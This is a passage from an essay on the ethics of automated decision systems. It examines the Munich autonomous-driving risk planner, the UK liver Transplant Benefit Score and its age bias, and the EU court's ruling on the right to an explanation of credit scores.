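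Critics object that agreement doesn't justify a rule. Whether the girl's extra years of life are a good reason to spare her doesn't depend on how many people voted for it. The visitors also tended to spare people of high social status over homeless people, and hardly anyone thinks that cars should do so. Preferences also differed by region, so if agreement made a rule right, a car would have to give less weight to youth after crossing certain borders.

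The survey may not measure what people want cars to do, because the website made visitors choose between the victims. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of treating people equally and found that most people preferred it. The German rule about age is probably more popular than the 40 million decisions suggest.

Awad and colleagues replied to this kind of worry that even a perfect set of rules is useless if the public rejects it and refuses to use the cars. They did not say that governments should obey the majority, only that officials who go against a strong preference, such as the one for sparing children, should know about it and be ready to explain themselves. This defence is sensible, but it supports using the survey to find which rules most need explaining, not to justify any of them. Preferences might have a larger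 role when arguments can't settle the choice, for instance if several rules are equally defensible and a country has to pick one.

### Sharing out risk on an ordinary day

Cars constantly divide risk between people, and crash dilemmas are an extreme case of this. Suppose a car is passing between a truck and a cyclist. Every ten centimetres it moves away from the truck makes the passenger slightly safer and the cyclist slightly less safe. Almost all such manoeuvres end without harm, but over many millions of them some people will get hurt, and the car's usual position in the lane will partly determine who.

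Geisslinger and colleagues, whose driving program was the earlier example of a cost function, argue that every such program distributes risk, whether or not its designers intended it to. Governments do the same when they set speed limits. A city that allows 50 km/h on a street where 30 would be safer accepts some injuries in return for quicker journeys. Designers can't require zero risk, because all driving carries some.

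Thinking in terms of risk makes the question less gruesome, but somebody still has to justify how the risk is distributed. The cyclist beside the truck could complain that she bears a risk for the sake of a stranger's journey. One reply is that she also benefits from road traffic, which brings her parcels and would bring her an ambulance. That reply works only if her share of the benefits is reasonable given her share of the risk. This condition gives designers some reason to put more of the risk on the passenger, who chose the trip and is protected by a steel frame.

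### How the Munich planner scores a path

Christoph Lütge, a member of the German commission, co-wrote an earlier paper by the Munich team on the ethics of risk. His university, TUM, headed its interview with him, *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, with the line "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". The team's planner contains no instruction about whom to hit. It takes whichever path has the lowest score, so the ethical choices are in how the paths are scored.

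1. A neural network predicts where every other road user is going, as a spread of likely positions around a most likely path. From this the program calculates the probability of a collision at each moment.
2. A formula fitted to American crash records estimates the harm from the masses and speeds involved, the angle of the collision and the area of impact. People in vehicles have one version of the formula, and pedestrians and cyclists have another. Neither uses age or gender, in keeping with the German rule.
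3. The program takes the highest product of probability and harm along the path as that person's risk.
4. It sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless there is nothing better. If overtaking some cyclists is too dangerous, for example, the car stays behind them.
5. It scores the remaining paths. If no acceptable path is left, it drops the penalties for discomfort and slow progress and considers only risk.

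The risk score combines several principles. Let Rᵢ be the risk to person i, Hᵢ the harm a collision would do to her, and n the number of road users. The main terms are then:

Overall risk: J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n

Equality: J_E = the average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of people

Worst-off: J_M = (the largest Hᵢ)^γ, with γ at least 1

The program multiplies each term by a weight and adds the results. Geisslinger and colleagues have a reason for each term. Minimising overall risk alone could leave one person with a very high risk, so they add the equality term. In both terms, a likely bruise and an unlikely death count the same if probability times harm is equal, so they add a third term for the worst possible harm, however improbable it is. They take this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members.

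Because the formulas are public, we can look for cases where they go wrong. Suppose one path gives the passenger a risk of 0.02 and the cyclist a risk of 0.04, while another gives each of them 0.045. The second path is worse for both. But the first path scores 0.03 for overall risk and 0.02 for inequality, a total of 0.05, while the second scores 0.045 and 0, a total of 0.045. If these two terms have equal weight and nothing else separates the paths, the car takes the second path because its total is lower. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. The worst-off term may prevent this choice in some cases, but not if the worst possible harm is the same on both paths.

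A further term reduces how much a person's risk counts if she is responsible for the danger, whether because she broke a traffic rule, is driving something heavy, or had more room to avoid the collision. The designers think this is fair and hope it will discourage people from stepping out in front of cars they know will stop. They acknowledge that the program can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for her life. If the program ignores age here too, a six-year-old who chases a ball into the road gets the same reduction as an adult who ought to know better.

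The formula for this term in the 2022 preprint also seems to contain a mistake. The program subtracts the sum of rᵢRᵢ, where Rᵢ is a person's risk and rᵢ is their degree of responsibility, between 0 and 1. This sum has the same weight as the overall-risk term, but the program divides only overall risk by the number of people. With two people on the road, each person's risk therefore adds half its value to the score, while a responsibility of 0.6 subtracts 0.6 of it. Together, the two terms would then reward the car for endangering the responsible person. The designers say they chose the shared weight to prevent this, and dividing the reduction by the number of people as well would fix it. As with the wrong odds in Lin's school bus example, outsiders can find the problem only because the calculation was published.

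### Two thousand simulated drives

The team tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded on real roads and others created to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. The team weighted all the tested principles equally and left out responsibility because the simulated road users follow fixed paths whatever the car does.

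Most risks were close to zero, so the team looked at the hundred highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk lowered these risks for every group compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, and exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. By the commission's vaccination argument, this is a good result compared with the standard planner, since every group gains. Compared with the selfish planner, however, the ethical planner puts the passenger at slightly more risk to protect people outside the car.

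However, these risk values are the program's own estimates, and we should expect a program that minimises its estimates to score well on them. The simulated crashes are a more independent check. They mostly agreed with the estimates, but the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The team attributes this to inaccuracies in its risk model and the small number of crashes. That may well be right, but the benefit to the most vulnerable people is so far better supported by the program's estimates than by the simulated crashes.

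Other researchers have since tried to improve on the planner. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) also assigns a risk to every road user but uses a different prediction network, which is a sensible place to start because every risk value depends on the predictions. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) cites the planner and proposes judging paths by human reasons. That is closer to what a victim's family would ask about, though someone still has to decide how much weight to give each person's reasons.

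### Who defends the weight?

A simplified version of the score shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose path A puts a risk of 0.02 on the passenger and 0.06 on a cyclist, and path B puts 0.05 on each. Path A has the lower total, 0.08 against 0.10. Path B is better for whoever is worst off, since the highest individual risk is 0.05 instead of 0.06. Let the score be

w × total risk + (1 − w) × highest individual risk

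where w is a number between 0 and 1 and the car takes the path with the lower score. Path A scores 0.06 + 0.02w and path B scores 0.05 + 0.05w. These are equal when 0.01 = 0.03w, so the choice flips at w = 1/3.

| Weight w on total risk | Score of path A | Score of path B | The car takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.050 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.064 | 0.060 | B |
| 1/3 | 0.067 | 0.067 | either |
| 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.075 | A |
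| 1 | 0.080 | 0.100 | A |

A designer who chooses path B accepts 0.02 more total risk to lower the highest individual risk by 0.01. That makes sense only if she gives the highest risk more than twice the weight of the total. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but she can't use it to decide whether the person at highest risk should count for that much.

The choice of path can also depend on whether the score uses total or average risk, which looks like a matter of bookkeeping. The Munich planner uses the average. If we put the average into the simplified score, path A's figure is 0.04 and path B's is 0.05, and the choice flips at w = 1/2. A car with w = 0.4 would therefore take path A if its designers had added up the risks and path B if they had averaged them.

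For the same reason, the equal weights in the simulations are not neutral. Suppose a collision would do the cyclist harm of 0.6 on path A and 0.5 on path B, where the car is going more slowly. If γ is 1, the worst-off term, which ignores probability, differs by 0.1 between the paths, while the average risk differs by 0.01. With equal weights, the worst-off term would easily outweigh the average. The exponent γ is there to shrink the worst-off term, but then someone has to justify the value chosen for γ.

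Geisslinger and colleagues say the weights should come from a social consensus, and don't claim to have found the right ones. They propose to study what users prefer, and suggest that the answer might vary between countries or individuals. Individual choice is hard to defend, because a passenger who sets the weights for her own car also sets them for every cyclist she passes. A survey of the whole public would at least include the cyclists. Using one to settle the weight would be easier to justify than using the Moral Machine to settle whether age counts, since there are decent arguments on both sides of w = 1/3 and no obvious argument for any exact figure.

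The public would still need to hear those arguments first. A designer who sets w at 0.2 could say that the cyclist has no airbag and gains nothing from the passenger's trip, so protecting her is worth some extra total risk. A designer who sets it at 0.5 could reply that path B more than doubles the passenger's risk to lower the cyclist's by a sixth. The German crash clause seems to allow either weight, because neither depends on who the cyclist is.

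## The British liver allocation score: published reasoning with a disputed result

The Munich team tested its formula only in simulation, but British hospitals have used a published scoring scheme on real patients since March 2018. When a liver becomes available, a program ranks people on the national waiting list by their Transplant Benefit Score, and the person at the top usually gets the first offer. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, says in *National Liver Offering Scheme* that the scheme aims to get more years of life from the available livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list.

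NHS Blood and Transplant publishes the rules for ranking patients, the patient facts those rules use, and regular reports on the results. Few carmakers have explained their decisions so fully. Yet doctors and patient groups have argued for years that livers go to the wrong people under the score, so the scheme is a good test of whether open reasoning leads to right answers. According to the organisation's *Liver Transplantation Report*, 781 people were on the list on 31 March 2025, and about 70 per cent of those who join the non-emergency list get a transplant within two years.

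Before 2018, each transplant centre received the livers donated in its own area and chose among its patients by how badly they needed one. A working group began comparing alternatives in 2013. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group had to find the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. It recommended ranking patients by benefit, which combines a patient's need with how much a particular liver would help them. Ranking by need alone might give livers to people who would die soon even with a transplant, while ranking by results alone might give them to people who could safely wait.

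### How the score is built

Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe the two statistical models behind the score, which they built from national records of patients and transplants. The calculation has four steps:

1. The first model estimates the patient's chance of being alive on each future day if she stays on the waiting list.
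2. The second model estimates the same chances if she receives the liver on offer.
3. The program adds up each set of chances over the next five years, or about 1,825 days. Each total is the number of days she can expect to live during that period.
4. It subtracts the total without a transplant from the total with one.

If W(t) is her chance of being alive on day t without the transplant and T(t) is her chance with it, then:

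Score = [T(1) + … + T(1825)] − [W(1) + … + W(1825)]

The models use 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood tests and any tumours, and six about the donor and the match between the two. Days of survival after the fifth year add nothing to the score. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the reason given for this limit, which is that data were readily available for five years but not for longer periods.

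The score doesn't apply to every liver. Emergency patients come first, and a random draw sends about one liver in ten to a separate list for people with unusual conditions. Livers from donors who died when their hearts stopped, rather than from brain death, still go to transplant centres, which choose the patient themselves.

To see what the five-year limit does, suppose we know exactly how long two patients would live. Anna, who is 30, would live 3 years without a transplant and 35 with one. Brian, who is 65, would live 1 year without a transplant and 12 with one.

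| Years that count | Anna's gain | Brian's gain | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35 − 3 = 32 | 12 − 1 = 11 | Anna |
| First 5 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 | Brian |
| First 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Brian |
| First 14 | 14 − 3 = 11 | 12 − 1 = 11 | either |
| First 20 | 20 − 3 = 17 | 12 − 1 = 11 | Anna |

The cap reduces Anna's 35 years and Brian's 12 to the same 5, so they differ only in how long each can wait. Even with ten years of data, Brian would still get the liver, and Anna overtakes him only if the program counts more than 14 years. If Anna would also die in a year without a transplant, the five-year score would treat them as equal, although she stands to gain 34 years and he only 11.

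Narayanan and colleagues point out that about 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so most groups can expect to live about 4.5 of the five years that the score counts. The score is then roughly 4.5 years minus the patient's expected survival without a transplant, so it mainly measures need. The older system also ranked patients by need, and the main argument for replacing it was that the new one would take account of how well patients did after a transplant.

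### Two groups who lost out

The first concerns were about patients with liver cancer. In March 2023 Attia and colleagues published a letter in *The Lancet* about what they called implausible output from the algorithm. The waiting-list model predicted that patients with cancer would live longer than otherwise identical patients without it. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score.

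Narayanan and colleagues suggest how this could have happened. The developers used separate sets of equations for patients with and without cancer, and fitted each set to different people. The cancer patients in the records may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each set could look sensible by itself, and the absurdity would appear only when somebody ran the same imaginary patient through both.

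Some transplant doctors defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023), a reply to the letter. According to a reader's comment on Narayanan's essay, they argued that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. If so, making some cancer patients wait may be reasonable, but it would still be odd to predict that adding cancer to a patient's record lengthens her life.

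The dispute about age became widely known in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. She had learned by accident that the score existed. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

In 2024 Attia and colleagues tested the effect of age using records from the Scottish transplant unit, supplemented with synthetic data. They had complete records for 1,808 patients who were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. They compared people aged 25 to 49 with people aged 60 or over, using a standard measure of liver disease called UKELD to check that the two groups were equally ill. These are the median results:

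| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients scored almost twice as high, and nearly all of the difference came from the prediction about waiting. Some older patients could reach a winning score before they were ill enough to qualify for the list, while many younger patients could reach one only if they had severe disease. Trivedi's claim is slightly stronger, since it implies that no younger patient could ever score high enough.

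So the cap is only part of the explanation. It removes the young patient's advantage after the transplant, and the waiting-list model then ranks her behind an older patient with equally severe disease. That ranking is accurate if she really can wait longer. Narayanan and colleagues accept that it is accurate, but Attia and colleagues suspect that the waiting-list data are biased. One reason for doubt is that the sickest patients often leave the list early because they get a transplant, so the records contain little about how long they would have lived without one.

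### Is the result wrong?

The answer depends on which of the scheme's two aims matters more. If the goal is to prevent deaths on the waiting list, the next liver should go to whoever is likely to die soonest, often an older person. Death rates on the list did become more equal across age groups after the scheme began. But a score that ignores survival beyond five years is badly suited to the other aim, getting the most years of life from each liver.

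According to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*, younger patients already waited longer under the old system, before 2018, but the gap has grown since.

The evidence that the scheme saves lives is limited. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 10 to 11 per cent of patients who joined the list before the change died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Since the change, the figure has varied from 6 to 12 per cent, depending on the year. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. These figures can't isolate the effect of the score, because the scheme replaced regional offering with national offering on the same day that it introduced the score, and the pandemic came two years later. Narayanan and colleagues accept that follow-up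 studies attribute saved lives to the new system, but they suspect that the benefit comes from measuring need better and reaching patients in regions that used to have too few livers.

### What publication achieved

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group identified a problem in the published proposal and told the planners through the official consultation that the cap would underestimate the benefit to younger people. The planners kept the cap, both then and when they revised the score in 2022. Narayanan and colleagues could not find out why. They add that the developers mentioned the cap as a limitation in a 2024 paper, but not its effect on the young.

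This supports Lin's belief that outsiders can spot mistakes if designers explain themselves in advance. But the designers did not have to answer the objection, and the scheme ran for more than five years before a newspaper made the problem hard to ignore. A duty to publish reasons would do more good if designers also had to reply to criticism in writing, so that others could judge the reply.

The cancer fault is weaker evidence for the value of outside scrutiny, because the people running the scheme seem to have acted on it before outsiders explained it to a wider audience. NHS Blood and Transplant introduced new estimates to correct the fault in October 2022, five months before the letter appeared in *The Lancet*. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, credits that change to the scheme's own monitoring.

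What designers publish also matters. Public accounts of the score mostly describe its inputs, such as age and blood tests, but Narayanan and colleagues argue that the thing a model predicts often matters more for fairness. Someone could study all 22 inputs without guessing that the program counts survival only up to five years. The list can also mislead readers about which inputs affect the score. The current policy includes whether the patient is in hospital, but in May 2023 NHS Blood and Transplant set the weight of that input to zero for patients without cancer. The policy doesn't include the weights, and in April 2025 the seven groups were still complaining that these were unclear.

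When Meredith asked the health service how the score worked, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She eventually found an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who worked with Attia. She could use it to see how strongly age affected the result without following the equations, which was more useful to her than a list of inputs.

### The score in 2026

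The complaints contributed to an official review. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, said the review would consider the views of patients, the public and clinicians before advising NHS Blood and Transplant's senior managers. In September 2025, PSC Support's *NLOS* responded to the draft recommendations. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood.

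The draft recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed an appeals process, a calculator that patients could use, and a simpler score based on need, which might include quality of life. A score based on need would change the scheme's aim as well as its arithmetic. It wouldn't give Anna credit for her extra decades of life, but it might stop ranking her below an equally ill older patient. PSC Support welcomed the proposals but complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect.

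Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* in December that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote both of Attia's papers, so one of the score's critics is now helping to replace it. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still includes age and ranks most patients by the Transplant Benefit Score, so the old score remained in use at the start of 2026, more than ten years after the patient group's warning.

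### Showing that a decision is correct

The philosophers Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu argued in 2026 that people should demand justifiability from a system instead of transparency. A justifiable system can show why its decision is correct, and they think that if it can do this, nobody needs to know how it works. They imagine an opaque program that makes recommendations and a second program that writes an argument for each one. The argument need not describe how the first program reached its answer. A doctor reads the argument and accepts or rejects the recommendation on its merits.

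In the main example, Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would spoil his enjoyment of food, and he sees little point in living without the meals he shares with his community. A program correctly recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnic group, which correlates with facts like these. Dave may reject this advice if he learns only that the program used his ethnicity, whereas hearing the argument about food would let him and his doctor see why the advice is good.

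Muralidharan and Savulescu argue more generally that programs mostly rely on proxies, and that knowing the proxy doesn't tell us whether the decision is right. They cite an American program that allocated extra health care by predicted medical spending. Researchers could see how it calculated spending, but they still had to ask whether care should depend on spending. If it should depend on need, the program underestimated the needs of black patients, who were sicker than white patients with the same predicted spending.

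The liver score supports this argument quite well. Statisticians can read equations of this kind, yet the cancer fault still affected patients for years. The patient group that objected to the cap in 2015 didn't need the equations to ask whether survival over five years was the right thing to maximise, which is a question about justification.

The best reply is that if we can't see the workings, a false justification may go undetected. Muralidharan and Savulescu consider a bank that refuses a loan to Sam, a black man with a credit score of 680, and tells him that he needed 720. The same bank refuses similar white applicants only if they score 660 or less. Either standard would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everybody, so nobody could detect the discrimination from a single refusal. They answer that auditors should compare the bank's justifications across many cases, which is how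 we check human bankers, whose minds we can't read.

Such an audit would probably catch the bank, but it could easily miss the problem with the liver score, because the cap applies to everyone and the justifications would be consistent. Suppose the second program's explanation to Anna was that Brian would die within a year without the liver and live at least five years with it. Both statements are true and together sound like a good reason, but she would not learn that the first program had left out 30 of her 35 years.

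Muralidharan and Savulescu also want auditors to check whether the justifications are sound, and a careful auditor might ask about those missing years. The second program could output the argument that everyone's next five years matter equally, whatever their age. People who support the German ban on weighing age in crashes might accept this respectable argument, but the developers counted five years because they had data for five years. Now that longer records are available, their reason for the cap is weakening, whereas the equality argument would justify keeping it permanently. Patients who heard only the equality argument wouldn't know that they had good grounds to ask for a change.

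Muralidharan and Savulescu also assume that a person will read the justification and can overrule the program. The liver scheme gives surgeons less freedom. A surgeon offered a liver for Brian can accept or decline it, but she can't give it to Anna instead. The choice between the two patients depends on the formula, so Anna can't learn why she lost from an argument that leaves out how the formula works. A public calculator would let her change her age and see how her score changed, though somebody would still have to explain why the program stops counting after five years.

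## A refused phone contract: what the person affected is owed

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, suggested that companies could explain automated decisions much as the liver calculator does, by showing how different details would have changed the result. The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, whom the court called CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator refused because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor.

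CK asked how the agency had scored her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic facts about her equally, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. But the score it sent her indicated very good credit, which did not seem to explain why the operator had turned her down.

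An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019. The city authorities in Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling because they held that the agency had explained enough, although it had told her nothing more since the ruling. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked the EU court what the agency owed her. The EU court answered more than five years after the 2019 ruling.

### What the court required

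The Vienna court had consulted an expert, who thought the agency should give CK her personal data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the agency's answer. The court worried that without such a check an agency could give people any explanation, true or not.

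The EU court instead held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form short and clear enough for her to follow. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people couldn't understand them. The complexity of the agency's system doesn't excuse it from explaining. But the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how.

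The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, so the agency can't substitute a more presentable account of how it reached the score. It has to explain the score that led to the refusal, even if the equally weighted score is different.

Suppose an agency gives a customer up to 100 points for each of three factors, and she needs a weighted score of 50. The agency tells her that the factors count equally, but the program gives 80 per cent of the weight to her neighbourhood and 10 per cent to each of the other two.

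| Factor | Her points | Contribution at equal weights | Contribution at the real weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 81 | 27 | 8.1 |
| Years at her address | 90 | 30 | 9.0 |
| Neighbourhood | 21 | 7 | 16.8 |
| Total | | 64 | 33.9 |

She would pass easily if the weights were equal, but with the real weights she fails, and would still fail with full marks for age and years at her address. A faithful explanation could be a single sentence, such as "You would have passed if your neighbourhood had scored at least 42 points." She could understand that without seeing the formula, and could object that her neighbours' debts are poor evidence about her.

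She couldn't check whether the explanation was true, though. The court's ruling on trade secrets dealt with part of this problem. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must hand the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the EU court held that no member state may decide the matter in advance like this. An independent body can therefore compare the formula with the explanation. But the customer first has to get her case that far, and few people would spend years on a contract worth 10 euros a month.

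CK could pursue the company that scored her credit, even though the phone operator refused her the contract. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU court ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

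### The duty in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a related right to an explanation. Under the current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when a decision affects someone legally or in a similarly significant way and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the deployer, the organisation that used the system, to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include credit assessment.

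Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. CK already has one under the GDPR rule on decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help, so it would be more useful to a customer whose application went to a clerk who weighed the score against other evidence.

This right has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date, but people can't use it before 2 December 2027. The amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed neither the general date nor Article 86, but it postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until December 2027. The National Law Review confirms that the delay covers credit assessment. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides about the original proposal, explained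 that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so Article 86 may already apply but has no practical effect. The same reasoning fits the final law.

Even then, the right may not apply to many existing systems. The act will cover systems put on the market before the December date only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A credit agency could launch a scoring program in November 2027, make no significant changes to its design, and never have to provide an Article 86 explanation. It would still owe customers like CK an explanation under the GDPR.

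### Planning and contesting

Suppose Dun & Bradstreet was right about CK, and she would have stopped paying after two months. It isn't obvious what she loses if she never learns how the agency worked this out.

The EU court reasoned that people need to know why an automated decision was made to properly exercise their GDPR rights to contest it and express their point of view. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has defended a broader version of this argument. She thinks people need explanations to look after their interests within institutions, both by planning ahead and by holding decision-makers to account.

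The argument holds even if the refusal was correct. Nobody knows beforehand which refusals are correct, so a right to reasons only for mistaken decisions would be useless. Reasons can also help a customer whom the agency has scored correctly. If she learns that an unpaid bill lowered her score, she can pay it before she applies for a mortgage.

But people can plan with little explanation. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk examines counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have to be different for her to get another result. An applicant for a residence permit might learn from an immigration program that she needs more money in the bank. This helps her get the permit, but she has to take the requirement on trust because she doesn't learn why the money matters. Often many different changes would have been enough, but current methods usually produce only a few, so whoever selects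 them influences what she does next.

Pamuk's more troubling example is about programs that estimate whether a child is at risk at home. If such a program told parents what they must do to get their child back, such as giving up alcohol or moving house, they would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. The explanation would make them more able to get what they want, but it would also give the state more power over how they live.

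The woman in the invented phone contract example has a similar problem, though her position is much less serious. She now knows that she could pass by moving house. But she would like to know why her neighbourhood should make up 80 per cent of her score, and the counterfactual doesn't explain that. A counterfactual may therefore be enough for planning, but anyone who wants to contest the rule itself needs the company's reasons for it.

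### Power over other people

In the public-reason tradition, which owes a lot to Rawls, political power is legitimate only if the people who hold it can justify it with reasons that those subject to it could accept. The philosopher Seth Lazar applies a similar idea to computer systems. He argues that people who use them to govern others owe the public an explanation, because without one the public can't tell whether these people are using their power legitimately.

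This argument holds even when every decision is correct. If your neighbour got into your bank account and paid the treasury exactly the tax you owed, the amount would be right, but you could still complain that she had no authority to collect it. Officials do have authority, but only within limits, and citizens can't tell whether officials are keeping to those limits unless someone explains what their systems do.

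In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. Pamuk cites reports of 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half, and says the students were shown no evidence or grounds. Even if every revocation was correct, the public had no way to know whether the department was following the policy it had announced. A counterfactual explanation might have made things worse, because students would have learned which phrases to avoid, giving the department some control over what they wrote.

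The argument from power applies to private companies, as well as governments, to the extent that people can't avoid them. We normally let businesses choose their customers, and if other phone operators make their own assessments, CK could have tried one of them. But if they all buy the same score, one agency's formula determines whether she can get a contract anywhere.

It is less clear that this argument gives CK a right to an explanation of her own score. Pamuk wants what she calls a system-level justification, which is a public account of how a system distributes benefits and burdens, with a defence of that distribution by standards people have settled politically. A credit agency might state how many unpaid bills it prevents by using people's neighbourhoods in its scores, and how many reliable people in poor districts are refused as a result. Voters could then decide whether to allow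 the practice. CK would benefit from this as a citizen, but she would also need an individual explanation to find out whether the agency had applied its rule to her correctly.

### Reasons as a form of respect

Companies may also owe people reasons simply out of respect. A company that refuses someone without giving a reason treats her as an object to be sorted rather than as a person who can judge whether its reasons are any good. If this is right, CK is owed reasons even if she can't do anything with them.

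The argument from respect would apply to too many cases. A man who declines a second date owes nobody his reasons, and most people would find it rude to demand them. CK's case feels different because she wants an ordinary service and a company has judged her using a file she hasn't seen. But those facts concern her ability to contest the decision and the company's power over her. Adding a reason to a form letter also doesn't necessarily make it less cold. So I doubt that respect adds much to the other two arguments here.

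In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) quotes the technology scholar Meg Leta Jones, who thinks that treating a person in a wholly computational way reduces that person's dignity. If so, an explanation is the wrong remedy, because the agency would still have treated CK that way. Jones's worry supports a right to have a human decide.

### The case against a right to an explanation

The philosophers Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg deny that people have a right to an explanation of most algorithmic decisions. One way to support their conclusion is to ask what kind of explanation people would be entitled to. The formula would be accurate, but the EU court agrees that CK couldn't use it. A counterfactual would be easy to understand but would leave out the reasons. An account of everything that influenced a large trained network might be too long for anyone to follow. The court's phrase about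 procedure and principles seems to describe something in between, which probably exists for a simple credit score but may not for a network with millions of internal numbers.

Explanations may also cost accuracy. Suppose that among 1,000 reliable customers an opaque program wrongly refuses 40, while a simpler program that the agency can explain wrongly refuses 60. If the law insists on the simpler program, twenty more people lose out. On the other hand, customers who know the reasons should be better at appealing. Let a be the share of wrongly refused customers who win an appeal when they have an explanation, and b the share who win without one. The simpler program leaves fewer people wrongly refused if

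60 × (1 − a) < 40 × (1 − b)

If nobody can win without an explanation, a has to be more than a third. If a quarter can, a has to be more than a half. I expect a to be tiny for a cheap phone contract, because hardly anyone will appeal, but it could well be higher for mortgages. The agency might also avoid the trade-off, since, as Pamuk notes, it can extract counterfactuals from an opaque program without opening it up. Customers would then have less to argue with, though. And someone who believes that power requires justification needn't accept this calculation, because she thinks people can have a complaint even about a system that makes fewer mistakes.

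A related view is that accuracy and a right of appeal are enough, because someone with access to the whole file can review the case without the customer having to understand it. The EU court's ruling gives this view some support by treating the right to check one's personal data as separate from the right to an explanation. If the agency had an old address for CK, she could find and correct it without learning anything about the scoring. But she wouldn't think of arguing that neighbourhoods should count for less unless she knew how much they counted. Reviewers also make mistakes. The Vienna authorities reviewed the agency's answer and found nothing wrong with it, even though an Austrian court had already ruled it inadequate.

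Cox associates a more ambitious argument with the legal scholars Aziz Huq and Cary Coglianese. They think that objections to automated decisions establish a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. On this view, if the agency's program predicts unpaid bills better than a bank manager would, CK has no complaint that a program judged her. Cox replies that this argument works only if we know what "better" means. We may know all the facts and still be unsure what we ought to do, which she calls normative uncertainty. She thinks it is a mistake to respond by just picking an objective and building it into the machine, because that ignores how much is at stake and can lead the machine to pass over an option that is at least as good by every standard we take seriously and better by some.

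To see how this could happen, suppose a designer is 60 per cent confident that credit checks should only protect companies from losses, and 40 per cent confident that they should also keep people from losing essential services. On the first view, refusing a certain customer is better than accepting her by 1 unit. On the second, it is worse by 10. If the designer builds in the view she finds more likely, the program refuses. If she weighs both views, refusing has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 compared with accepting, so the program should accept. (This assumes that we can measure both views on one scale, which is debatable.)

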